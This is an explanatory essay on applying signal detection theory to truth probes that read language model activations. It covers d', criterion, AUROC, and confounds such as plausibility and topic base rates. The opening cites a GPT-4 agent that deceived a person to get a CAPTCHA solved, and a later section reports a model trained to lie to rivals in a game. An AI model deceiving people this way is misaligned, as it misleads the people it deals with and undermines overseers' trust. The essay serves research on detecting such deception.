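# Separating sensitivity from bias when scoring language model truth probes

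## Truth probes and the measures used to score them

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and scores how likely a statement is to be true. Researchers build them because a model's written output does not reliably reflect the information it holds. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites an agent built on GPT-4 that wrote in its private scratchpad that it should not reveal it was a robot, then got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have poor eyesight.

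Signal detection theory is a set of statistical tools that long predates truth probes, with roots in radar engineering and the psychology of perception. It applies to anything that sorts cases into two kinds on noisy evidence. Truth probes do this, so the tools need little adaptation. The theory splits performance into sensitivity, which is how well the scores separate the two kinds, and the criterion, which is where the cut-off between "yes" and "no" lies. It is harder to tell whether these tools can distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks something that usually accompanies it, such as how plausible a sentence looks or how often statements on its topic are true.

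### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the open model that *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) studied most closely, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 activations per token at each layer. An eight-token sentence therefore produces about a million activations, and anyone building a probe must first decide which to use.

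Most researchers probe one layer at a time, using the activations at the last token of the statement, which is often the full stop. They choose the last token because a token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark tested this choice. They gave a model a prompt that ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and a request to label the claim TRUE or FALSE. Then, one position and one layer at a time, they replaced the activations with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Swaps in three places affected the model's answer: at the city's name, at the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They built their probes on the activations at the end of the statement because they hypothesized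 that these hold information about the claim as a whole.

A linear probe reduces the list of activations, h, to a single score by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the products. If w is the list of weights, the score is w·h. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the training set's average activation from h, then pass the sum through the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1 so that it can serve as a probability of truth. Geometrically, w is a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the score is how far along that direction a statement lies. A threshold on the score sets a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, with statements on one side counted as true and those on the other as false. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) calls this boundary the truthfulness hyperplane.

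A probe's weights are learned, usually from labeled statements. Marks and Tegmark filled templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" with right and wrong countries, then trained probes on a random 80% of a dataset and tested them on the other 20%. Most probes are trained with one of two methods.

Logistic regression repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability for true statements and lower it for false ones, until no further adjustment helps. The other method computes w directly, by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark call the result a mass-mean probe.

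Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions from the same data. Suppose the statements also vary in a second feature, such as sentence length, which the model represents along a direction that is not at right angles to the one for truth. Logistic regression will tilt w to cancel the interference, which improves classification on similar data but means that w no longer points along the truth direction. The difference of means does not tilt. For test data drawn from the same source as the training data, Marks and Tegmark add the tilt back by multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which turns the method into Fisher's linear discriminant analysis (1936). In their larger models, the two kinds of probe classified about equally well. But when they added the probe directions to a model's activations, the difference-of-means direction shifted the model's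 TRUE and FALSE answers more, most clearly in the 13-billion-parameter model.

More elaborate probes exist, but it is not clear that they are worth the added complexity. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four types and found that logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate, while a small neural network did worse. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) still use logistic regression and projection onto the difference of means in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*.

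Probes can also be trained without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which answers each question in a set both "Yes" and "No" and looks for a direction along which the two answers' probabilities of being true add up to 1, with one of them close to 0. Neither condition is specific to truth, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) later argued that the direction the method finds need not correspond to knowledge.

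### Truth or expectation

A probe might score "Paris is in France" above "Paris is in Spain" because its direction tracks truth, or because it tracks only how probable each sentence is. Language models are trained to predict text, and after "Paris is in" they assign a much higher probability to "France" than to "Spain", so either direction would rank the two sentences the same way.

Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of .85 between whether a statement was true and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it, across a dataset of statements that place cities in countries. A probe could therefore do very well on this dataset by tracking log probability alone, and testing it on more statements of the same kind would not show whether it tracks truth.

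This second property is called plausibility, meaning how likely or expected a statement looks, apart from whether it is true. A confound is any property that correlates with truth in the data, so that a probe can score well by tracking it. Plausibility is the confound that worries people most, but base rates can produce another. If most of the training statements about France were true and most of those about Spain were false, a probe could learn to detect the country and ignore the claim. Marks and Tegmark concede a subtler case in their own work. Because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements, they could not separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

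### Signal detection theory

A radar operator has to decide whether a mark on a screen is an aircraft or noise. Radar researchers developed a general mathematical theory of such decisions in the early 1950s (Anderson, 2015, *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*), and psychologists adopted it almost at once. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) applied it to people trying to detect a light against a uniformly lit background. The theory suited psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, because Gustav Fechner had already proposed in 1860 that the same stimulus produces a slightly different sensation each time. David Green and John Swets set out the full theory in their 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, and it then spread to memory research, medicine and lie detection.

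The theory proved useful in radiology. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) reports that the profession found this disturbing and mysterious until it emerged that the radiologists differed partly in response bias. Some needed less evidence than others to report disease, which is a different problem from poor eyesight and has a different remedy.

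For a truth probe, the "signal" is a true statement and the "noise" is a false one. (For a lie detector the signal is the lie, which reverses everything, so it pays to check which convention a paper follows.) Once the probe has a threshold, two proportions describe its performance completely:

- The hit rate, H, is the share of true statements that the probe classifies as true.
- The false alarm rate, FA, is the share of false statements that the probe classifies as true.

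The probe misses a share 1 − H of true statements and correctly rejects a share 1 − FA of false ones, so these two rates add no information beyond H and FA.

The standard model behind the measures assumes that the scores of false statements and the scores of true statements each follow a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation but a higher mean for true statements. Scores are scaled so that false statements have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mean for true statements is then d' (pronounced "d-prime"). This is the distance between the two means, and it measures sensitivity. The threshold is at t on the same scale.

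To recover d' from the two rates we need the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(p) is the point with a share p of the area to its left. So z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1. Φ is the same function run backwards, from positions to proportions. The share of false statements above the threshold is FA = Φ(−t), which gives z(FA) = −t. The share of true statements above it is H = Φ(d' − t), which gives z(H) = d' − t. Subtract the first from the second and the threshold drops out:

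d' = z(H) − z(FA)

Take the average of the two instead, with a minus sign, and the result is t − d'/2, the distance from the midpoint between the two distributions to the threshold. This is the criterion:

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate the theory with a d' of 2 and a threshold at 0.5, which give H = .9332 and FA = .3085. The midpoint is at 1, so c is −0.5. A negative c means that the threshold is liberal, or biased towards answering "true", while a positive c means a bias towards "false" and a c of 0 means no bias. A d' of 0 means that the scores do not separate true statements from false ones, and a negative d' means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones.

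In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate, which differs from its meaning here. Definitions of c also vary. In the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy measures c from the mean of the noise distribution rather than from the midpoint. His worked example has 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials, which gives a d' of 1.17 and a c of 0.385. The same data give a c of −0.20 when it is measured from the midpoint, so the sign of c can depend on the reference point alone.

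"Criterion" is a slightly odd word for a probe. A person in an experiment adopts a criterion and can move it when the experimenter changes the rewards or the proportion of signals, whereas a probe's threshold is usually a by-product of training. In the set-up of Poulis and colleagues, for instance, a probability of one half corresponds to a boundary through the average activation of the training statements, and that boundary can be used without anyone having considered whether it is in a sensible place.

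If a very good probe scores every true statement above the threshold, H is 1 and z(1) is infinite, so d' has no finite value. Stanislaw and Todorov describe several corrections. The most common replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of statements of that kind. Another adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of true and false statements, whether or not the rates are extreme. Either works for most purposes, but a large d' then depends partly on the size of the test. Under the first correction, a probe that makes no errors gets a d' of about 5.2 on 100 true and 100 false statements, and about 6.6 on 1,000 of each.

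### The ROC curve and the area under it

The hit rate H and the false alarm rate FA describe performance at one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H against FA as the threshold moves from very strict to very lax. Changing c moves the operating point along a curve, while increasing d' moves the whole curve towards the top left corner, where H is 1 and FA is 0. Psychologists usually obtain their curves by asking people to rate their confidence, and a scale with six ratings yields only five points. A probe gives every statement a numerical score, so the full curve can be plotted directly from the scores.

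If both axes use z-values instead of proportions, the standard model predicts a straight line with a slope of 1. A different slope means the two distributions differ in spread, so the d' computed from a single threshold depends on where that threshold is.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. For example, if three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs. The exception is 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

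Landy proves the general case by cutting the area under the curve into thin horizontal strips. The height of a strip is the share of true statements that score some value s. Its width, from the curve to the right-hand edge of the plot, is the share of false statements that score below s. The strip's area is therefore the chance that a randomly drawn true statement scores s and a randomly drawn false one scores lower. Adding up all the strips gives the chance that the true statement scores higher than the false one.

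An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect ranking, and anything below 0.5 means that the ranking runs backwards. Only the order of the scores matters, so it makes no difference whether a researcher uses the raw sum w·h or the probability that comes out of the logistic function. No assumption about normal distributions enters either. When the scores do follow two normal distributions of equal spread, AUROC and d' carry the same information. The difference between the two randomly drawn scores is then normal too, with mean d' and standard deviation √2, and the chance that it exceeds zero is

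AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)

A d' of 2 thus corresponds to an AUROC of .92.

### Two probes with the same accuracy

Most people would first score a probe by its accuracy, the share of statements it classifies correctly. Suppose two probes are tested on 100 true and 100 false statements. Probe A classifies 70 of the true statements and 30 of the false ones as true, so it gets 70 + 70 statements right. Probe B classifies 95 of the true statements and 55 of the false ones as true, so it gets 95 + 45 right. Both probes classify 140 of the 200 statements correctly, an accuracy of 70%.

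For probe A, z(.70) is 0.52 and z(.30) is −0.52, so d' is 1.05 and c is 0. For probe B, z(.95) is 1.64 and z(.55) is 0.13, so d' is 1.52 and c is −0.89. The last two columns of the table assume normal distributions of equal spread.

| Probe | H | FA | Accuracy | d' | c | AUROC | Accuracy if c were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .70 | .30 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 | .77 | 70% |
| B | .95 | .55 | 70% | 1.52 | −0.89 | .86 | 78% |

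Probe B separates true from false statements considerably better than probe A, but its threshold is too low, and the resulting errors cancel that advantage. Raising the threshold by 0.89 standard deviations increases probe B's accuracy to 78% without retraining. A new threshold would not improve probe A's accuracy, and applying probe B's original criterion would reduce it to 64%.

The algebra shows why this happens. On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of H and 1 − FA, and in terms of the two quantities that comes to

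accuracy = ½[Φ(d'/2 − c) + Φ(d'/2 + c)]

Accuracy depends on both d' and c, so a single accuracy figure cannot determine either of them. Any pair of rates with H − FA = .40 gives 70%. A probe with a hit rate of .99 and a false alarm rate of .59 also scores 70%, but its d' is 2.10, twice that of probe A. An accuracy of 70% on a balanced set does imply a minimum d'. For a given d', accuracy is highest when c is 0, so under the standard model no probe with a d' below 1.05 can reach 70%.

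On an unbalanced set, accuracy depends on the base rate (the share of statements that are true) as well as on sensitivity and bias. If 90% of the statements were true, probe B would be 90% accurate and probe A would still be 70% accurate, with every d' and c unchanged.

Poulis et al. and Lee et al. both score their probes by AUROC, which avoids the problem because it does not depend on any one threshold. But AUROC gives no information about c. Probe B has a higher AUROC than probe A (.86 versus .77), but at the threshold it came with, it classifies more than half of all false statements as true.

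## What sensitivity and criterion can and cannot identify in theory

A researcher can calculate d' or AUROC from scores and labels alone. The result measures how far apart the two labeled groups' scores are, whatever the reason, so a confound such as plausibility can raise it just as truth would.

A truth probe can have a d' above zero without measuring truth, because nobody can change whether a sentence is true while keeping everything else about it the same. The score may track some other difference between the true and false statements. Vision researchers rarely have this problem because they make the signal themselves. Tanner and Swets controlled the light that their observers had to detect, so a d' above zero could only come from the light. They couldn't observe the evidence inside a person's head, so they used signal detection theory to infer it from yes and no answers. A probe's scores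 can be observed directly, so anyone can plot the distributions for true and false statements.

Psychologists also use a test of sensitivity measures that is uninformative for the AUROC of a fixed probe. Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, names invariance as the key feature of a sensitivity measure, meaning that it should stay the same when the experimenter changes the rewards or the proportion of signals but not the person or the stimuli. A person can fail this test, but a fixed probe's AUROC always passes because moving the threshold doesn't change the scores. The probe's d' can change with the threshold, but only if its scores for true and false statements don't follow normal distributions of equal spread. We can't tell from either result whether the scores track truth.

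### A probe that reads only plausibility

A hypothetical probe scores statements only on their plausibility. Plausible statements score +1 on average and implausible ones −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. In the test set, 80% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones are plausible.

The probe calls 84% of plausible statements true, since Φ(1) = .84, and 16% of implausible ones. The hit rate is therefore .8 × .84 + .2 × .16, or about .70, and the false alarm rate is .2 × .84 + .8 × .16, or about .30. Without rounding they are .705 and .295, which gives a d' of 1.08 and a c of 0. For the AUROC, there are four kinds of true-false pair to add up:

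| True statement | False statement | Share of pairs | Chance that the true one scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Implausible | .64 | .92 |
| Plausible | Plausible | .16 | .50 |
| Implausible | Implausible | .16 | .50 |
| Implausible | Plausible | .04 | .08 |

Weighted by their shares, these give an overall AUROC of .75. By the usual standards, the truth probe is mediocre and has no response bias.

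We can split the statements into plausible and implausible strata and score the probe in each. Among plausible statements, H and FA are both .84, so d' is 0 and c is −1. Among implausible statements, both rates are .16, so d' is again 0 and c is +1. The pooled d' of 1.08 came entirely from a criterion shift of two standard deviations between the strata. The threshold was the same in both strata, but plausibility raised the scores of true and false statements alike. Shifting both distributions relative to a fixed threshold changes c in the same way as moving the threshold.

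If the split is reversed, so that 20% of true statements and 80% of false ones are plausible, the same probe gets a d' of −1.08 and an AUROC of .25. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a similar effect in practice. Some probes that had previously done well fell below chance on data where true statements tended to be less likely than false ones.

A probe that reads truth, with normally distributed scores and a d' of 0.97, has the same AUROC as the plausibility reader, .75. These two probes differ in the shape of their ROC curves, because the plausibility reader's pooled scores are a mixture of two normal distributions. Its d' therefore depends on the threshold: 1.08 at a threshold of 0, 0.94 at 1 and 0.70 at 2. The truth reader's d' is 0.97 at every threshold. But the shape can't distinguish the plausibility reader from a third probe, attached to a model that has the right belief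 about 80% of both plausible and implausible statements. If this probe scores +1 on average for statements the model takes to be true and −1 for the rest, its scores for true statements are the same 80/20 mixture as the plausibility reader's, and so are its scores for false ones. The two ROC curves are then identical, and no statistic that uses only pooled scores and truth labels can tell these two probes apart, however large the test set.

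Changing the correlation between plausibility and truth distinguishes the plausibility reader from the truth reader. The table gives pooled AUROCs for both readers and for a mixed reader that responds to both plausibility and truth. The mixed reader's score is 2 higher for true statements than for false ones, and another 2 higher for plausible statements than for implausible ones.

| Probe | d' within each stratum | AUROC, 80/20 split | AUROC, truth and plausibility unrelated | AUROC, 20/80 split |
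|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility reader | 0 | .75 | .50 | .25 |
| Truth reader | 0.97 | .75 | .75 | .75 |
| Mixed reader | 2 | .95 | .84 | .65 |

The mixed reader's AUROC within either stratum is .92. Pooling the strata overstates this value when plausibility is positively correlated with truth. When the two are unrelated, pooling understates it, because the shift between strata widens the score distributions of both true and false statements. So a fall in AUROC from one test set to another does not show that a probe ignores truth. On the reversed set, the mixed reader has a lower AUROC than the truth reader, although it is twice as sensitive to truth.

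### Topics and pooled scores

A topic's base rate, like plausibility, can raise a probe's measured sensitivity even if the probe doesn't track truth. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of statements about France and Spain, and 80% of those about France are true but only 20% of those about Spain. A probe that gives every statement about France one score and every statement about Spain a lower one has an accuracy of 80%, an AUROC of .80 and a d' of 1.68, although its scores depend only on the country. With a 90/10 split, its AUROC would be .90. Its AUROC within either topic is .50, and its overall AUROC would also be .50 if half the statements about each country were true.

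Medical statisticians know this problem from studies that combine patients from several hospitals. In *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009) simulated a test that was equally accurate at two study centers but gave higher readings at one of them. When 36% of people at one center and 83% at the other had the disease, the pooled ROC curve overstated the test's accuracy. When 50% had the disease at both centers, the pooled curve lay below each center's own curve.

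There is an exact formula behind this. AUROC is an average over true-false pairs, so it splits into pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups:

pooled AUROC = λ × (within-group AUROC) + (1 − λ) × (between-group AUROC)

Here λ is the share of pairs whose two members come from the same group. Bulut (2026) states the formula in this form in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, and *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the weight of each pair of groups. In the plausibility example, λ is .32, the within-group AUROC is .50 and the between-group AUROC is .87.

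λ becomes small when there are many topics. If ten topics are the same size and have the same proportion of true statements, only a tenth of the pairs compare two statements on the same topic. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) constructed a score that ranks every positive case above every negative case within its group, but ranks the groups in an arbitrary order. When half the cases in each group are positive, the score's pooled AUROC is ½ + ½Σq², where q is each group's share of the data. For ten equal groups that is .55, so a probe could separate true from false statements perfectly within every topic and still score close to chance on the pooled data.

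Bulut applied the formula to a related kind of probe, which predicts from a model's activations whether its attempt at a math problem will end in the right answer. At the fourth token of the attempt, the probe had a pooled AUROC of .849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare attempts at the same problem, its AUROC was .496, about chance, because its scores tracked which problems were hard. On a separate collection of about 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, scoring each attempt by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded gave an AUROC of .873 without using the attempt itself. If a dataset has only one attempt per problem, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC contains no within-problem comparisons.

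For truth probes, the remedy is to compare true and false statements within each topic. Janes and colleagues' covariate-adjusted ROC curve does this. For each true statement, one calculates the share of false statements on the same topic that score below it. The average of these shares is the adjusted AUROC. The curve uses a separate threshold for each topic, set so that every topic has the same false alarm rate.

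When a dataset has too few statements per stratum for this, we can still test whether the probe adds information beyond the confound. In the plausibility example, the label "plausible" or "implausible" alone has an AUROC of .80. The plausibility reader's AUROC of .75 is lower than that, and so is the truth reader's. But combining the truth reader's score with the label in the best way raises the AUROC to .88, while adding the plausibility reader's score leaves it at .80.

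*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a scale. The floor is what a chosen set of simple inputs already predicts, the ceiling is what the full input could predict, and a probe's result is the fraction of the gap that it recovers. Garg measures prediction by R², the share of variance explained, and tests the scale on transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies. On a new kind of data, a probe's R² fell from .64 to .40, but the ceiling also fell, from .82 to .47, and the fraction recovered rose slightly, from .78 to .82. The new data were less informative, and the model's activations still held about the same share of the available information. Raw probe scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare even without a confound.

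### Labels that never disagree

With an 80/20 split, plausibility and truth still disagree for some statements, and a large enough sample of those statements will show which one the probe follows. If every true training statement were plausible and every false one implausible, the training set would contain no such statements. Training on truth labels would then be the same computation as training on plausibility labels, and the resulting probe could equally well be called a truth probe or a plausibility probe.

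Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a game where the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials could be detecting either. On rival trials, they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC against one label is one minus its AUROC against the other.

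For a version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reward to lie to rivals every time, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of .006 on rival trials. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score did not mean that the true bit was missing. The prompt had stated the bit, so the probes may have read a retained copy. The probes fitted on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels. Jayabahu also reports two probes on Llama-3.1-8B that were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials but had AUROCs of .080 and .986 on the same rival trials, so held-out accuracy did not establish how either probe would perform once the labels differed.

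### One regression for sensitivity and criterion

When all four combinations of truth and plausibility occur, a single regression gives the quantities of interest. Let T be +½ for a true statement and −½ for a false one, and let P be +½ for a plausible statement and −½ for an implausible one. Then fit

Φ⁻¹[P("true")] = β0 + β1T + β2P + β3TP

where P("true") is the probability that the probe, with its threshold, classifies the statement as true. This is a probit regression, and Φ⁻¹ is the function z from before. The coefficients follow from writing out the two rates within a stratum. Setting T to +½ gives z(H) = β0 + ½β1 + β2P + ½β3P, and setting it to −½ gives z(FA) = β0 − ½β1 + β2P − ½β3P. Their difference is d', and minus their average is c:

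- d' = β1 + β3P
- c = −β0 − β2P

β1 is the average of the two within-stratum d' values, and β3 is the change in d' from implausible to plausible statements. The criterion shift from implausible to plausible statements is −β2, and the average criterion is −β0. For the plausibility reader, β2 is 2 and the other three coefficients are 0. A truth reader unaffected by plausibility has a positive β1 and a β2 of 0. Under perfect aliasing, T and P are always equal, so the data determine only the sum β1 + β2.

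The coding matters when comparing results. *SDT GLM* uses the simpler model without plausibility and codes the signal as 1 or 0. With this coding, β1 is still d', but −β0 is the criterion measured from the mean of the noise distribution, as in Landy's handbook chapter. Logistic regression gives coefficients about 1.8 times as large as probit regression for the same separation. Kornbrot traces the logistic version to Luce's choice theory, which replaces the normal distribution with a logistic one.

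Interpreting β3 as a change in sensitivity assumes that the scores of true and false statements have the same standard deviation, which should be checked first. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 for true statements and 1 for false ones, and the mean for true statements is 2 higher. With the threshold at t above the mean for false statements, z(H) − z(FA) is 1.33 + t/3. If plausibility raises every score by 2, a fixed threshold that was 2 above the false statements' mean is now level with it, and the calculated d' falls from 2 to 1.33. The regression would give a β3 of −0.67 even though plausibility did not change how well the scores separate true statements from false ones. Computing an AUROC in each stratum avoids this error because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. A z-ROC slope other than 1 is a sign that the standard deviations differ.

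### Small cells, repeated items and uncertainty

Crossing truth with a confound leaves fewer statements in each cell, so rates of 0 and 1 are more common. The standard corrections for these rates can then create differences between strata. Suppose a probe classifies every true statement as true in both strata and has a false alarm rate of .10 in both. If one stratum has 20 true statements and the other has 80, the most common correction gives hit rates of .975 and .994, and d' values of 3.2 and 3.8. This gap of more than half a standard deviation comes entirely from the difference in sample size. Landy reports a finding by Hautus (1995) that always adding half a case to every cell is less biased, but this does not remove the gap. Using equal numbers of statements in every cell removes it, as does using the scores themselves, which do not produce infinite values.

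Within-stratum estimates are also noisier than pooled ones. The sampling variance of z(H) is roughly H(1 − H)/(nφ²), where φ is the height of the normal curve at z(H). With 100 true and 100 false statements, the 95% interval around the plausibility reader's pooled d' is about ±0.37. With an 80/20 split, each stratum has 20 statements of the rarer kind, and the interval around β1 is ±0.52. A 95/5 split leaves five and widens the interval to ±0.96. The more closely plausibility follows truth in a dataset, the more the estimate depends on the few statements where they disagree. With 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, the interval for the 80/20 split narrows to ±0.17.

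Scoring without the threshold makes the estimate more precise without requiring more statements. Psychologists often have only a person's yes or no answers, but a probe gives every statement a numerical score. Regressing that score on T, P and TP, then dividing the coefficient of T by the residual standard deviation within cells, estimates the same average d'. With 100 true and 100 false statements, this narrows the interval from ±0.52 to ±0.35. Getting the same interval with the threshold would take more than twice as many statements.

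All these intervals assume independent statements. Truth datasets tend to break that assumption, since one template may produce "Paris is in France", "Paris is in Spain" and several rewordings of each. If every claim has ten rewordings whose scores are correlated at .5, then 1,000 sentences contain about as much information on the average score as 180 independent ones. Janes and colleagues face the same problem with measurements from both ears of the same newborn, and they handle it by bootstrapping over clusters. They repeatedly sample children at random with replacement, keeping both ears together, and recompute the result each time. For a truth probe, the cluster would be the fact or the city. Each cluster should also stay together when the data are split into training and test sets, or the probe will be tested on reworded versions of its training examples.

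### The best criterion and the intercept

A criterion of 0 maximizes accuracy when half the statements are true. For other base rates, suppose a share p is true, and let x be a statement's score in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two means. The curve for true statements is then centered on d'/2 and the curve for false ones on −d'/2. The ratio of their heights at x is

exp[−½(x − d'/2)²] / exp[−½(x + d'/2)²] = exp(d'x)

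Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the prior odds, p/(1 − p), to give the odds that the statement is true. Calling it true is the better bet when those odds exceed 1, which happens when x is greater than

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'

Landy derives the general formula, which also allows for unequal costs: if a false alarm costs k times as much as a miss, ln k joins the numerator. (Landy's version has an extra d'/2, because of its different reference point.)

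With 90% of statements true and a d' of 2, the best c is −1.10, which raises accuracy from 84% at c = 0 to 93%. With a d' of 1, the best c is −2.20. At that criterion the probe calls nearly every statement true, and its accuracy is only slightly above the 90% it would get by calling them all true.

A criterion shift is therefore not always a fault. In the 80/20 test set, a plausible statement has an 80% chance of being true. A probe with a within-stratum d' of 1 would make the fewest errors with a c of −1.39 for plausible statements and +1.39 for implausible ones. A β2 well above 0 may mean that the probe is responding to plausibility instead of truth, or that it is combining real evidence about truth with a sensible prior. Only β1 distinguishes these two cases. A prior learned from one dataset becomes a bias on another where plausibility and truth are correlated differently.

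Changing the overall base rate of the training data has a different effect on a logistic probe from changing the base rates of topics. A logistic probe models the log odds of truth as w·h plus an intercept, b. By Bayes' rule, the log odds are the sum of two terms:

ln[p/(1 − p)] + ln[f(h | true)/f(h | false)]

The functions f describe how common an activation pattern is among true statements and among false ones. If a researcher keeps a random share p₁ of the true statements and a random share p₀ of the false ones, neither function changes, but the prior odds are multiplied by p₁/p₀. The log odds therefore change by ln(p₁/p₀) for every h, which shifts b by that amount and leaves w unchanged. For example, keeping all the true statements and one in nine of the false ones adds ln 9, or 2.20, to the intercept b. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves that this kind of sampling changes only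 the intercept and notes that only the logistic link has this property. *Combining case-control studies for identifiability and efficiency improvement in logistic regression* (2021) credits Prentice and Pyke (1979) with the underlying result. Epidemiologists rely on it when they compare patients with healthy people without knowing how common the disease is.

The argument holds when the model is well specified, meaning that the log odds are linear in h. This is exactly true when the two classes have normal distributions with the same covariance. When the model is wrong, the best linear approximation depends on where most of the data lie, and *Local case-control sampling* (2013) gives an example in which resampling the classes changes the decision boundary. The theorem also assumes a large sample. A probe with 4,096 weights, trained on a few hundred examples with a penalty on large weights,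 may well change direction somewhat when the classes are resampled.

A difference-of-means probe also keeps its direction when the class balance changes, for the simpler reason that each average comes from one class only. Its threshold does move, because the boundary that Poulis and colleagues use passes through the average training activation, which lies nearer to the more common class. This boundary puts c at (p − ½)d', which is 0 for a balanced training set. With 90% true statements and a d' of 2, c is +0.80, on the opposite side of 0 from the best value of −1.10.

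Base rates that differ between topics still change what a probe measures. If the researcher keeps different shares of true and false statements for each topic, the added term ln(p₁/p₀) depends on the topic, which the activations encode. For example, if the researcher starts from balanced data and keeps statements so that those about France are 80% true and those about Spain are 80% false, the log odds of truth rise by 1.39 for every statement about France and fall by 1.39 for every statement about Spain. No single intercept can fit both shifts, so w tilts towards whatever direction distinguishes France from Spain. By contrast, an uneven base rate shared by all topics mostly moves the criterion, which is easy to correct afterwards.

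### How far AUROC can be trusted

There is a good case for making AUROC the default measure of a truth probe. It needs no threshold, does not assume that scores are normally distributed, and does not depend on the overall base rate. Duplicating every false statement five times does not change it, so figures from test sets with different overall base rates are comparable. Neither accuracy nor d' at a single threshold has all these advantages.

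AUROC is independent of the base rate only while the scores within each class keep the same distribution. If the extra false statements all come from one topic, the distribution of false scores changes and so does the AUROC. This can reverse the ranking of two methods. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 ways of scoring a language model's uncertainty on four question-answering tasks. In 66 comparisons, one method had the higher AUROC on every task separately but the lower AUROC on some mixture of the four. Converting each method's scores to ranks within each task removed all 66 reversals, but it also discarded any real differences between tasks. Reversals do not always occur. In a set of confidence scores from an image classifier, there were 15 comparisons in which one score did better on every family of image corruption, and in all 15 the same score also did better on every mixture of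 the families.

The appropriate AUROC depends on how someone will use the scores. If a probe will only rank answers to the same question, the average within-question AUROC is the right figure, because cross-question pairs are irrelevant. A monitor that applies one threshold to everything a model writes needs scores that are comparable across topics. A pooled AUROC reflects this comparability, and it should come from a mix of topics like the one the monitor will encounter.

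The area under an ROC curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold, but classifying statements with a probe still requires one. Janes and colleagues object that AUROC is the chance of picking the diseased member of a pair, a task no doctor faces. They prefer the hit rate at a fixed, tolerable false alarm rate. The plausibility reader and the truth reader with a d' of 0.97 have the same AUROC of .75, but at a false alarm rate of 1%, the truth reader's hit rate is 8.7% and the plausibility reader's is 4.0%. A probe that ranks statements well on two datasets can also need a different threshold on each.

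### What a crossed design leaves open

In a crossed design, truth and plausibility vary independently or in opposite directions, so β1 no longer includes the effect of plausibility, but it still includes the effect of everything else that correlates with truth within the strata. Even a perfect crossing with log probability would not rule out Marks and Tegmark's concern that their probes might have found "commonly believed" instead of "true", unless someone also labeled the statements for how widely people believe them. Researchers can cross only the confounds they have thought of, and each additional one doubles the number of cells.

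Coarse strata cause a related problem. Suppose plausibility is continuous and normally distributed, true statements are one standard deviation more plausible on average, and a probe reads only plausibility. If the statements are divided at the midpoint into plausible and implausible halves, the probe still has a d' of about 0.6 in each half, rather than 0, because the true statements in each half are still more plausible on average than the false ones. Using log probability itself as P in the regression, or using many narrow strata, removes most of this remaining d'. Both methods require log probability to be a good measure of plausibility, but long or oddly worded sentences have low log probabilities for reasons unrelated to plausibility.

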